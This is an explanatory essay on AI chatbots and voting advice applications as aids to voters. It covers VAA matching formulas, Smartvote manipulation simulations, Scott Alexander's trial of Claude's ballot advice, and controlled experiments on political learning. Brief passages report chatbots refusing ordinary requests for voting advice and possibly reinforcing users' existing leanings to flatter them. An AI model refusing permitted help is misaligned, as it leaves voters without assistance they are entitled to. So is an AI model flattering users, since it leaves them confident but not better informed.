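# AI advisors for voters: whether they can improve democratic participation, and what part they might play in decisions after AGI

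## What is an AI voting advisor, and how does it reach a recommendation?

An AI voting advisor is an AI system that a person consults about an election. It may supply facts about the candidates, compare their positions or suggest one of them, but the person decides and casts the vote. Most of these advisors are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which serve as voting advisors whenever a voter asks them about an election.

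Such a chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text and writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Its developer trains it further on people's ratings of its answers and gives it standing instructions, and many chatbots can also search the web. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to more capable AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions differ and people disagree about how to tell when it has arrived. AGI matters for voting because an AGI advisor would have more knowledge of water rights or pension funding than the voter, and more than the experts the voter might have asked to check its answer.

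### Why voters look for help

Voters wanted advice long before there was software to give it, and the economist Downs (1957) gave the standard explanation in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*. He reasoned that a rational person gathers information only as long as the next piece is worth more than the resources it takes, which are mostly time. Even free information takes time to absorb. Being informed can help a voter support the better party, but the voter gains from this only if a single vote decides the election, which almost never happens in an electorate of millions. The expected benefit is therefore close to nothing, however much the outcome matters to the voter. Downs concluded that most people who know little about politics are behaving sensibly, and their choice is known as rational ignorance.

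The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) gives the value of a vote as p × [V(D) − V(R)] − C. Here p is the chance that the vote breaks a tie, the bracket is how much better candidate D would be than candidate R, and C is the cost of voting, to which one can add the cost of studying first. One of the more generous estimates puts p at around 1 in 10 million in very close US states, and far lower in safe ones. Even in a close state, a voter who expects to be $10,000 better off under D can expect to gain only about a tenth of a cent from choosing correctly, which is worth less than an evening spent reading.

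The weak point in this argument, though, is the term in brackets, because Downs's voter counts only personal gains. In the encyclopedia's own imaginary case, the voter cares about everybody, and D would do a trillion dollars more good than R. At odds of 1 in 10 million, the same vote is then worth $100,000, which makes a few evenings of study look worthwhile. The odds are also in dispute. Some models make p much smaller, while at least one philosopher defends a value of no less than one divided by the number of voters. Many people also vote out of duty or loyalty, without calculating any of this. Rational ignorance is therefore best read as an explanation of why so many people do not study, which leaves open whether they should. Downs listed four groups who have good reason to study anyway: those who enjoy politics, those who expect a near tie, those who want to sway other people's votes,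 and lobbyists.

The longer the ballot, the more a voter has to learn. The Texas Tribune's *Here's your 2026 Texas ballot for the November election* lists the statewide offices that Texans filled on November 3: governor, lieutenant governor, attorney general, land commissioner, agriculture commissioner and comptroller. Texans also voted for members of Congress, the state legislature and the State Board of Education, and for judges. Many people with firm views about the governor could not say what a comptroller does. Judicial elections are a large part of the problem nationally. According to Bolts' *Your State-by-State Guide to the 2026 Supreme Court Elections* (2026), 32 states held elections for their supreme courts that year, for more than 60 seats. In 13 of those states, voters decided whether to keep a sitting judge, with no opponent to compare. Elsewhere, ballots are long because they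 list many candidates. In Denmark's 2026 general election, each voter had one vote and, in some districts, 132 candidates to choose from.

Voters have long relied on shortcuts, and the party label is the one that takes the least effort. Downs explained that comparing every policy of every party would take far too long, so voters compare the parties' general outlooks and treat each outlook as a sample of the policies behind it. This works as long as parties act more or less in line with what they profess, and a party that stops doing so loses its reputation for reliability.

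A party label doesn't help voters choose when it is missing or when all the candidates share it. Some states forbid candidates in nonpartisan judicial elections to declare a party, according to Ballotpedia's *State intermediate appellate court elections, 2026*. In a primary or a primary runoff, all the candidates belong to the same party. When Texan Republicans had to choose between Senator John Cornyn and Attorney General Ken Paxton in May 2026, many probably looked to endorsements instead, such as Donald Trump's for Paxton. The Texas Tribune noted that endorsement in its guide to the runoff, along with a political action committee's donations to a candidate for the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas. Newspapers, parties and civic groups have published such guides for generations, on paper and now online.

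People have long disagreed about whether such shortcuts add up to competent voting. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, an essay on the dangers of political ignorance, offers a reasonable test: the electorate as a whole should act "as if" its members were informed, even if individual voters know little. Shortcuts are more likely to pass that test in a race for governor than in an election for an appellate judge who has no party label and no opponent.

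In many multi-party democracies, voters can also use a voting advice application (VAA), a website that matches their answers to a questionnaire with the positions of parties or candidates by a fixed rule. The Dutch StemWijzer had 6,500 users when it went online in 1998 and recorded more than 9 million uses in 2023. Germans used the Wahl-O-Mat around 26 million times during the 2025 campaign. Those totals count sessions, and some people fill in the questionnaire several times, so Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2026), in *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?*, used national election surveys instead. In the most recent surveys, the share of people who said they had used a VAA ranged from 20% in Switzerland to 68% in Finland, both in 2023.

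### Four degrees of help

"Advice" can mean several kinds of help. Suppose a Texan wants help with the race for land commissioner. An advisor can supply facts, such as what the office does, who is running, and what each candidate has done before. It can compare the candidates on issues she names, such as coastal protection and the leasing of state land, and let her draw the conclusion. It can also recommend a candidate. If she has authorised it and the law allows it, it can cast her vote, which makes it an AI proxy rather than an advisor.

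Each degree of help shifts more of the judgement from the voter to the system. With bare facts, she still has to decide which issues matter, how the candidates differ on them and which candidate is best overall. A comparison does the second task for her, and usually part of the first, because somebody has to choose which issues to compare. A recommendation does all three, and she decides only whether to accept it. Being able to refuse is still valuable, but a voter who follows the advice without looking at the reasons has in practice come close to handing over her vote.

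Information and recommendations can overlap. A comparison that puts one candidate at the top of every row is effectively a recommendation. VAAs also combine the two, since their makers often describe them as information but they end by showing the user a ranking.

### How a voting advice application matches

A VAA needs a set of issues, the voter's position on each, the parties' positions on each, some measure of how much each issue matters to the voter, and a rule that turns all of this into one number per party. Political scientists use the word congruence for how closely a voter's policy views agree with those of the party or candidate the voter supports. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, a test of Gemini's party advice for German voters, define it as follows:

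congruence with party j = − Σᵢ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

In this formula, xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is party j's position on the same issue, and wᵢ is the issue's importance to the voter. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap between the two positions counts, not its direction, and Σ sums over all the issues. A party that agrees with the voter on everything scores zero, and disagreements push the score below zero, further on issues the voter cares about.

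This example compares a voter's views with those of two invented parties on three issues: taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy. Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5, as in the German election survey that Atkinson and Saproza used.

| Issue | Voter | Party A | Party B | Gap to A | Gap to B | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
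| Immigration | 8 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Climate policy | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total, all issues equal | | | | 6 | 4 | |
| Total, with importance | | | | 10 | 16 | |

If every issue counts the same, party B is nearer to the voter, at a distance of 4 against 6, because party A has one big disagreement with the voter, over immigration. If the issues are weighted by the voter's importance ratings, the gap on immigration counts once, the gaps on taxes five times and those on climate three times. Party A is then nearer, at 10 against 16, even though the voter's opinions are the same. A VAA usually converts the distance into a match percentage by comparing it with the largest distance possible. This voter would see B ahead by 87% to 80% on the equal count, and A ahead by 89% to 82% on the weighted one.

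The recommendation also depends on how the gaps are combined. The formula above adds them, which gives the Manhattan or L1 distance. Another common rule is to square each weighted gap, add the squares and take the square root. This gives the straight-line or L2 distance, which counts one large disagreement more heavily than several small ones. If the same voter's importance ratings are 3, 2 and 4, party A is nearer by simple addition, at 13 against 14, but party B is nearer by the straight-line rule, at 10 against roughly 10.4. Neither answer is a mistake, because the voter's opinions don't determine which rule is right.

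The Danish site *Kandidattest* uses this rule. The news outlet Altinget and the public broadcaster DR run it, their journalists write the statements (29 in 2026), and the candidates fill in the questionnaire themselves. Voters and candidates choose from "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". There is no neutral option, but the scoring includes a gap where it would be, so "agree" is two steps from "disagree" and one step from "strongly agree". The site adds up the steps between the voter's answers and each candidate's, then lists the nearest candidates. The distance on an issue counts double if the voter marks it as important, and triple if the candidate has marked it too.

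Placing "strongly agree" exactly one step beyond "agree" is an assumption, since nobody has measured the distance. In *Hidden Distances*, Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026) widened that gap to two steps and changed nothing else. The top candidate changed for 37.7% of their simulated voters and the top party for 21.9%. Halving the gap changed the top candidate for 28.2%. Altinget keeps no record of users' answers, so the researchers simulated voters by copying real candidates' answers and adding random changes. They also estimate that different spacings could move between 4 and 13 of Denmark's 175 seats, but they call these figures loose upper bounds. The estimate assumes that every user who reports following a VAA would follow the altered advice, and it counts switches in both directions without subtracting one from the other. The shares of changed recommendations are more reliable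 than the seat estimates.

### What small changes did to Smartvote

The most thorough stress test of a VAA examined Smartvote, the main one in Switzerland, which about a fifth of eligible voters used before the 2023 national election. In *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025) tested how much someone with bad intentions could gain by manipulating it. Using real answers from voters and candidates in 2019 and 2023, they changed one setting at a time, reran the matching and counted how often each party's candidates appeared in the top places that users see.

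The choice of questions distorted recommendations more than any other setting that the site's makers control. The researchers raised a party's share of recommendations by as much as 261% by keeping only those of Smartvote's 75 questions that suited it. In the canton of St. Gallen, using only the 12 questions most favourable to the Greens raised their share by 120%. Adding near-duplicates of a favourable question would also raise a party's share, because asking the same thing twice doubles its weight. Changing the distance rule changed a party's recommendations by up to 105%.

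The numbers behind the "more important" and "less important" buttons mattered less. Changing them produced shifts of about 15%, though in a consistent direction. Smartvote multiplies by 2 for "more important" and by a half for "less important". When the researchers used 10 and a tenth instead, parties of the left and right gained, and when they used values very close to 1, centre parties gained. Users do not see Smartvote's multipliers next to the questions, although it publishes them on another page.

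Candidates can raise their own rankings by giving less firm answers, which is perhaps the most troubling way to influence recommendations because it takes no inside knowledge. Smartvote uses the straight-line rule, under which cautious answers can place a candidate closer to a voter. Imagine a voter who answers one question with a firm no (0) and another with a firm yes (100). A candidate who gives a firm yes to both is 100 away on the first and 0 on the second, while one who answers "rather yes" (75) to both is 75 away on the first and 25 on the second. Simple addition puts both candidates at a distance of 100, but the straight-line rule puts the cautious one at about 79 and the firm one at 100. In the simulations, a party whose candidates answered less firmly raised its visibility by up to 248%. The average gain was 207% under the straight-line rule and 46% under simple addition.

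These figures are best cases for someone trying to cheat, and a large percentage can also mean that a small party started with very few recommendations. The attacks Berdoz and colleagues describe are hypothetical. They think manipulation through the choice of questions is unlikely, partly because the culprit would need to know in advance how people will answer. But even an honest operator has to choose the questions, the weights and the distance rule, and every choice helps someone. Accuracy barely separates the main distance rules. The top recommendation matched the voter's own preferred party 41.0% of the time with the straight-line rule and 41.8% with simple addition. This measure also assumes that voters already know which party suits them, and such voters have little need for the site.

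Outsiders can obtain the rule a VAA uses to reach its recommendations. The Swiss and Danish researchers could do this work only because the operators had disclosed their calculations and shared the candidates' answers. Smartvote's operator has since put a change of distance rule under review.

### How a chatbot gets from a question to a name

To recommend a candidate, a chatbot needs the same things as a voting advice application (VAA): issues, the voter's positions, the candidates' positions, weights, and some way of combining them. In a VAA, editors choose the issues, the voter enters positions and weights, the candidates or parties supply their own positions, and a published formula combines them. A chatbot has to derive all of these from text.

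Shortly before leaving for the polling place, our Texan might type, "I rent, I want lower taxes and better schools, who should I pick for the State Board of Education?" Answering involves six jobs. A web search is a distinct action that the user can often see, but much of the other work happens together while the model generates its reply.

The model first interprets the voter's request, using the message she typed, the developer's standing instructions and sometimes notes from her earlier chats. It has to identify which contest she means, and because the State Board of Education has districts, it may pick the wrong race without her address. It also has to determine how much help to give, which depends heavily on the developer's policy. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had instructions not to recommend candidates even when asked. But Atkinson and Saproza found that the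 models they tried would usually recommend somebody when pressed.

Models are inconsistent about whether they will recommend a party. The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users*, an ongoing study that has not been peer reviewed, gave 12 models from late 2025 or earlier a one-line self-description, such as "I am socially and economically liberal", and asked for one of three replies: Democrat, Republican or a refusal. Just over half of the 1,440 replies were refusals. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 6.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 91.7%. But when Atkinson and Saproza asked Gemini 3 Flash to fill in a column of a data file, it recommended parties for thousands of German survey respondents. The country and the permitted replies also differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that the same model may recommend a party or refuse depending on how it is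 asked.

Then the system has to infer her views. "Lower taxes" gives a position but no amount. "Better schools" gives no position, because every school board candidate supports better schools. She hasn't mentioned textbooks or charter schools, which may be the main issues in the race. The model fills these gaps with what people who write such sentences tend to think. Its guess may also be affected by the fact that she rents, or by something she asked last month. Atkinson and Saproza warn that earlier conversations will affect the advice real users get. An advantage of a chatbot is that the voter can begin with her own issues, whereas a VAA's editors decide in advance which issues count. A chatbot can also ask a follow-up question when she is vague. If it doesn't, it has to guess her priorities, which can change the recommendation. In the example above with invented parties, equal weights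 give her B, while guessed weights of 5, 1 and 3 give her A.

The advisor next searches the web, because a model's training ends at a knowledge cutoff and it will probably miss what the candidates promised during the campaign. The results depend heavily on the wording of the query, which the model usually writes itself. A careless query about a race for governor still finds hundreds of useful pages. But for a seat on the State Board of Education, there may be only a campaign site, a short news item and a questionnaire from an interest group, and a poor query can miss two of the three.

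The system has to choose sources from its search results. A candidate's website, a newspaper profile and an opponent's press release can all be accurate and still leave very different impressions. Downs observed that human persuaders can move a voter without stating a falsehood, by presenting only the facts that favour their side. A chatbot that favours no side can have the same effect if one candidate has a bigger website. A VAA largely avoids this problem by asking the candidates directly, and around 85% of electable candidates answered Smartvote's questionnaire. A chatbot has to reconstruct their positions from search results or training data, and Atkinson and Saproza cite earlier research in which LLMs struggled to match the positions German parties had given for themselves in the Wahl-O-Mat.

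Summarising introduces its own errors. When the model condenses several pages into a few lines per candidate, it drops conditions and exceptions first, so "would support vouchers if rural districts were exempt" becomes "supports vouchers". Because an LLM produces likely text, it can also fill a gap in the information with a position that is typical of similar candidates but that this candidate never took. Such errors are hard to notice because they read like the true statements around them.

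The last step is the ranking. The reply may well discuss issues and priorities, as a VAA's designers do, but the model doesn't have to apply the congruence formula or any other fixed rule. Atkinson and Saproza list some alternatives. The model might follow a directional logic, in which a voter mildly in favour of a policy should prefer the party that pushes hardest for it over one that is closer to the voter's view but lukewarm. It might discount promises that a party is unlikely to carry out, or use weights it learned from its training text. Each of these is a respectable theory of voting, and they can produce different recommendations, but our Texan sees only one name and a paragraph of reasons.

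Anyone with the candidates' answers and a spreadsheet can recalculate a *Kandidattest* result, so a voter, or an expert on her behalf, can check how it was reached. A chatbot's recommendation can't be checked this way. Even if a company published all the billions of numbers inside its model, nobody could work out from them how much weight the model gives immigration against taxes. The reasons in the chatbot's reply are of limited help, because the model generates them in the same way as the rest of the text, and they may not match what determined the answer. The answer may also vary. The AI Voting Advice Project set its models to the least random setting available and still sometimes got different answers to identical prompts.

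Berdoz and colleagues list the properties that researchers commonly expect of a safe VAA, and a general chatbot has trouble meeting most of them. Recommendations should be reproducible. The algorithm and every factor that influences the result should be open to inspection. Only the voter's views on the issues should affect the result, which is hard to guarantee if the system remembers other facts about her, such as that she rents her home. Smartvote also falls a little short, for instance by breaking ties according to candidates' last names, but outsiders know this because they were able to inspect how it works.

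Researchers can test a chatbot even if nobody can inspect how it works. They can give it thousands of voter profiles and compare its choices with those of a known rule, such as the congruence formula, to find out which parties it favours overall. However, they cannot tell an individual voter why she got a particular recommendation, and they have to repeat the test whenever the company changes the model.

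## Why might it help both voters with no time and voters who research carefully?

A recommendation that nobody can trace may still be worth having if the voter would otherwise have guessed. The blogger Scott Alexander builds his case for AI advisors on that comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*, which he published in May 2026, shortly before California's primary. He says outright that he isn't claiming AI decides better than people do. His argument has four premises, though he leaves the last mostly implicit:

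1. On lesser offices, many people vote without research, going by party, by somebody's endorsement or by a name they like.
2. For these voters, a few minutes with an AI advisor leads to a better choice than those methods do.
3. Other voters spend an hour or more on research, and an advisor improves it by finding records, explaining what the office does and showing what to check next.
4. Both kinds of voter still read the answer and decide for themselves.

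Alexander concludes that both hurried and careful voters should use an advisor, and he hopes the habit will help people make better political decisions after AGI. The standard for hurried voters is deliberately low, because an advisor only has to improve on what they would otherwise do. The political scientist Yamil Velez argues similarly in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* that critics should ask what the alternative is, since few voters will spend hours in a county clerk's office. More Better Thinking's *This Week, I Consulted AI Before Voting* calls the method minimally thoughtful, but still better than voting at random or staying home.

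### What Claude told him

Alexander described himself to Claude as a centrist liberal who wants more housing built and is wary of government overreach. He named Kelsey Piper, Matt Yglesias and Ezra Klein as favourite political writers. For each race, he asked for the candidates' biographies, policies and endorsements, the main differences between them, and advice.

One race was for superintendent of public instruction, the elected head of California's schools. Claude first explained that the office has little direct power because local districts control most budgets and teaching. It then used Piper's articles on education as a stand-in for Alexander's own views, and looked for a candidate who would support phonics-based reading lessons, stand up to the main teachers' union and be at least open to charter schools. Claude recommended Al Muratsuchi, a legislator who had co-written a law funding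 phonics-based teaching, and advised against Richard Barrera, the union's candidate. Alexander voted for Josh Newman, a former state senator, with Muratsuchi his close second choice. He says the advice was crucial in showing him what to research further.

He also asked about Measure A, which would renew a $48-a-year property tax for the Peralta community colleges. Claude reported that the colleges' accreditor had put them on probation in 2020 and fully cleared them in 2023, and that a flooring company with college contracts had given about half of the Yes campaign's money. It leaned weakly towards yes and also gave the case for no. Few voters would have learned about the flooring company on their own, and an endorsement list would not have mentioned it. This answer is the best evidence in the essay that an advisor can help a careful voter.

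### Five As, three Bs and two Cs

Alexander then graded Claude on ten races in which he had started undecided. An A meant Claude picked the candidate he eventually voted for, a B his second choice in a large field, a C someone he disagreed with but could understand, and an F someone he hated. Claude got five As, three Bs and two Cs.

Alexander calls the test informal, and its results are weak evidence. He was undecided and read Claude's analysis before he voted, so Claude may have earned some of its As by persuading him. One reader suggested comparing the advice with choices he had made before seeing it. He also set the grading scale and did the grading himself, with no baseline. On a yes-or-no measure, a coin flip would earn an A half the time. Even a perfect score would show only that Claude can predict Alexander's choices, and he might be wrong about which candidate would serve his aims.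 He did reject the advice in half of the races, which is good evidence that he was using his own judgement, but we can learn little from it about the quality of the advice.

Alexander also thinks he is about 50% happier with his choices than he would have been without AI, but satisfaction is a poor guide to whether AI improved them. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, warns in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that a chatbot may reinforce the way a user already leans. That would make the user more confident without necessarily informing them better.

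The failures he describes are more informative than the grades. In each case, Claude had to guess at something the prompt left out. The prompt included little about his views beyond housing and growth, so Claude treated him almost as a single-issue voter. It inferred from the word "liberal" that he leaned Democratic and steered away from Republicans. It also ignored fringe candidates, because he hadn't mentioned that he votes strategically only in important races and otherwise votes his conscience or for fun. Other models also guess along party lines. In the small test *LLMs as voting advice machines*, no Democratic or Republican profile received a recommendation for the other party.

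Alexander's remedy is a better prompt, which would put the writers first and tell Claude to cross party lines for a good enough reason. Some of his readers doubted that chatbots reliably obey such instructions. In his last question, he asked Claude whom it would recommend if it knew nothing about him or his beliefs. Claude changed four of its picks, and he liked three of the new ones better. Four cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that advice doesn't always improve as the advisor learns more about the voter. Batista tells voters to hide their preferences when asking for advice.

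### Checking the facts

A reader fact-checked the superintendent answer and reported six and a half errors or relevant omissions in 27 paragraphs in the comments at Astral Codex Ten. Claude had attributed to Piper a phrase she apparently never used, called a candidate union-backed when she only had a union background, and left out the superintendent's responsibility for school buildings. The published answer covers only eight candidates, while CalMatters (2026) counted ten. The same reader spent about 90 minutes looking for mistakes in the Measure A answer and found none.

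One of Claude's alleged errors was mostly correct. Claude had written that a candidate for superintendent could win outright in the primary with more than half the vote, which is true according to both Marin County's guide to the June election and the California Secretary of State's *Elections in California*. Its only mistake was to describe a separate education ballot with its own rules. Yet the reader called the claim about winning outright completely false, and Alexander conceded that it was the one serious mistake, even though both were attentive and one was deliberately checking facts.

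Claude's mistake about Newman could have changed a vote. Claude described him as less closely identified with phonics than Muratsuchi, but the reader found that Newman had made it central to his campaign. Alexander researched further and chose Newman. A hurried voter with the same views would probably have voted for Muratsuchi. Errors like this do the most harm to voters who have no time to check, and Alexander argues that these voters have the most to gain from AI advice.

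Alexander replied that he would expect about as many errors from a conversation with a smart election expert, and that the benefits outweigh them. That comparison seems fair for voters who treat the answer as conversation, but many won't, because it reads like a carefully edited guide. Claude's answer was also not an isolated case. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes an October audit of seven chatbots in which 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error.

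### Is it better than the other shortcuts?

In the superintendent's race, voters couldn't rely much on the usual shortcuts. Santa Clara County's *Primary Elections* explains that the ballot doesn't list candidates' parties because the office is nonpartisan. The Miami Herald reported that a third of voters were undecided in April, and an education professor at the University of Southern California admitted he had no idea what most of the ten candidates stood for. If he would have been guessing, nearly everyone else would have been too, and Claude's answer was surely better than a guess.

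Endorsements are harder for an AI advisor to improve on. The San Francisco Chronicle's *California needs a school superintendent who puts kids first. Here's our pick* (2026) chose Barrera, the candidate Claude had told Alexander to skip. The editorial board credited Barrera with good results in San Diego and a history of both standing up to teachers' unions and working with them, while Claude had treated the union's support as nearly his whole political identity. Neither reading is plainly wrong, but anyone can read the newspaper's case and criticize it in public, and the board has a record that people can judge. Claude had the advantage of starting from Alexander's concerns and explaining why the other candidates suited him less.

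Free guides are another alternative. LAist, a public broadcaster's news site in Los Angeles, published one on this race, and it also began by explaining how much local districts control. Alexander calls Claude's answer better than any voter guide he has seen. We can't tell from his test whether a hurried voter would do better spending ten minutes with Claude or with LAist's guide.

Claude also recommended Muratsuchi partly because it thought he was reasonably likely to reach the November runoff, but Barrera and Sonja Shaw, a conservative school board president, advanced instead. No candidate had topped 10% in the April poll, so Claude had little basis for the forecast. A voter who gave up a preferred candidate because of it would have gained nothing.

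Advice gets worse as races get smaller, which is where voters need it most. A reader in another discussion at Astral Codex Ten could find nothing useful online about two candidates for a water district, and ChatGPT did little more than quote their statements. Andy Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, considers this a general weakness, and complains in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that chatbots arrange candidates' promises neatly without checking them against voting records or donors. Claude did cite Muratsuchi's record as a legislator, but for a newcomer to the water board, the candidate's own statement may be the only information available.

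### What happens to the time saved

Alexander spent two hours on his ballot even with Claude's help, but other voters use it to save time. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, told The New York Times (in an article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer) that he had spent probably 20 hours researching his previous ballot and one hour on this one. He used Claude's summaries and checked some of the links. If every hour of reading were equally useful, he would have to learn 20 times as much per hour with Claude to be as well informed as he was before.

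People usually learn more in the first hour of research than in the twentieth, though, so he may have lost less than the figures suggest. He can also spend the 19 hours he saved on other things. Downs's reasoning would predict that when information becomes easier to get, people who used to read nothing should read something, and people who used to read a lot should be able to stop sooner. Whether the electorate ends up better informed depends on how many voters there are of each kind and how much each gains or loses.

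Checking an AI's answers also uses up some of the time it saves. Alexander's critic needed about two hours to find the problems in the superintendent answer, roughly as long as Alexander spent on his whole ballot. Few people will do that. Existing data doesn't show what people do when they fill out a ballot. The US Federal Trade Commission claims that consumers accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time, but The New Republic traced that figure to a Forbes article about Anthropic's research on its own users. A sensible compromise is to check only the claims that would change the vote if they were wrong, such as Newman's position on phonics. The voter has to know which claims those are, and an AI advisor can help by stating plainly what its recommendation depends on.

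### Who gains most

Cheap AI advice could make voters more equal, since people with money and connections have always been able to ask a friend who follows the school board. Robert Siebelink, a Californian who had 61 candidates for governor to choose from, said that using Claude felt like having coffee with a political expert, and he finished his ballot in under half an hour. The idea has some experimental support. Ash, Galletta and Opocher found that a chatbot made getting information seem easier to less-informed Californians, though it had no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted.

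But confident users may gain more. Alexander could describe his politics by naming three writers whose work Claude knew well, and most people have no such list. When Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, it declined. She got help by asking instead for well-regarded progressive groups and strategic options, but someone less used to chatbots might have given up. Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) reports that David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell University, gives his chatbot standing instructions to tell him what is true rather than what he wants to hear, and that he recommends putting the same question to several models. Paid models can also give much better answers than free ones. About half of American adults don't use chatbots at all, according to Pew Research Center figures that NPR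 cites.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose a less-informed voter goes from 1 to 4 on some scale of political knowledge, while a well-informed one goes from 6 to 12. Both know more, but the gap between them has grown from 5 to 8. The electorate is better informed, which is welcome, but the wider gap is a problem for anyone who wants voters to have equal political influence, because people who understand the ballot are better at using it to get what they want.

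Better design could shrink the difference in skill. One of Hall's readers objected that an advisor that waits for users to state their preferences would be useless to 95% of voters. The percentage is a guess, but the suggested remedy is sound. The advisor should ask about the issues the candidates disagree on and help people work out what they think.

### Is the effort part of the point?

Some critics would object even to accurate advice that everyone could get. One commenter on Alexander's essay wrote that if Claude is doing the work, the user isn't. The commenter argued that even people who vote by endorsement have to decide whose endorsements to trust and what to do when they conflict. The commenter would let AI gather information but not help voters weigh it, on the grounds that each shortcut makes the next one easier to accept.

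Alexander answered that looking up a party's endorsements and copying them takes no thought, and that a simple program could have done it in 2010. He wants AI to help people go from "zero thought" to "positive thought". The critic pointed out that people who read blog posts about elections already care about them, so AI is more likely to replace their thinking than to prompt it.

One good reason to care about the effort itself is that voters who never work through a ballot may lose the ability to recognise bad advice. Another is that an election result binds everybody, so each voter arguably owes the others some thought. Alexander tells the critic that people do owe it to the country to try to stay informed, but the two disagree about which effort counts. Finding out who chaired the education committee is drudgery, and requiring citizens to do it themselves is hardest on those with the least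 free time. Deciding how much phonics matters compared with a union's support is much closer to the purpose of voting.

Some voters have no views for an advisor to apply. Another of Alexander's readers had spent more than six hours on a first California ballot and often felt more confused than at the start. This voter had no opinion on education and wasn't comfortable asking Claude what values to hold. Alexander could tell Claude to use Piper's priorities because he already admired her. If a voter had no priorities to give it, Claude would have to supply values as well as facts to make a recommendation.

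Beth Simone Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University, suggests in Marketplace's report that people use AI to question their own thinking and prepare for conversations with neighbours about ballot measures, without asking it to decide for them. That would answer most of the critic's objection. It would also take longer than asking AI whom to vote for, so it suits careful voters better than those with little time.

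## Do AI advisors make voters better informed or better matched?

Alexander's ten races can't show what AI advice does for voters in general. Experiments come closer, because researchers can randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and others to use something else, then compare the groups. They look at whether voters know more, whether they choose a party or candidate closer to their own views (called congruence), and whether they vote at all.

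These effects can occur separately, so good evidence on one doesn't settle whether the others occur. A Texan who follows a chatbot's pick for land commissioner may get the candidate who suits her best and still not know what the office does. Her neighbour may learn a lot about coastal protection and still vote for his usual party.

### Chatbots against search engines

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. They estimate that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their choice. Nearly nine in ten of these users found the answers accurate. Because people who had believed a false answer would have said the same, the researchers also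 ran an experiment.

The researchers recruited 1,147 UK residents online and asked how far they agreed with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. Each person then used either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine to research two of these topics, chosen at random. Afterwards, everyone rated all the statements again. Their ratings on the two topics they hadn't researched showed how much opinions would have shifted anyway.

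Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less on the topics they researched. In the researchers' statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, and search users in 19.8.

The claim that chatbots work equally well goes slightly beyond the data. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible, but the plausible range for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. A gap of 0.13 would be half the size of the learning effect. The trial is good evidence that these chatbots did not leave people misinformed on these topics, but either tool could still have a modest advantage.

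Both groups also moved towards progressive positions on the topics they researched, by about the same amount, so the shift was not specific to chatbots. In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to argue for one side or to back whatever the user already believed. Neither version changed people's beliefs more than ordinary GPT-4o did.

Luettgau and colleagues point out that search engines and chatbots have both changed since the trial. Many search engines now show AI summaries, and newer chatbots usually search the web, which the ones in the trial did not. The trial also covered national debates that have been widely written about, so the result may not carry over to small local races.

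For hurried voters, it is often more relevant to compare using a chatbot with doing no research at all. *AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, reports two nationally representative US experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety, that each included a group with no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than that group and about as much as people using Google. This supports Alexander's argument that a few minutes with a chatbot are better than nothing, at least for learning facts.

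### BallotBot and the official voter guide

The next experiment used real ballot measures. Ash, Galletta and Opocher (*BallotBot*) recruited 1,463 California voters online in October 2024 and assigned each of them one of three measures on the November ballot. The measures proposed to raise the minimum wage, let local governments expand rent control, and increase penalties for certain drug and theft crimes. Half of the participants got the state's official voter guide as a web page, and the other half got BallotBot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and took its answers from the same guide.

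Both groups had the same information, so any difference came from how they accessed it. This is a demanding comparison, because many voters never open the guide and would get more from a chatbot. The full guide is 144 pages long, and only about half of the participants who had received it said they usually or always read it.

Participants answered five multiple-choice questions with their source open beside them, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers in the first page or two of the guide, and three were in-depth, with answers further in. The table shows the guide group's averages, and the BallotBot figures are those averages plus BallotBot's estimated effect.

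| Outcome | Official guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 76% | 89% |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Time spent on a question of their own | 25 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Opened information on another measure | 7% | 12% |
| Correct answers a week later, without help | 66% | 66% |

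BallotBot cut errors on the in-depth questions by more than half, from 24.3% to 10.6%. It made no clear difference on the basic ones, which people could answer by glancing at the top of the guide. The time saved on in-depth questions is less certain, because the researchers could no longer distinguish it from chance when they analysed the times on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to very slow answers.

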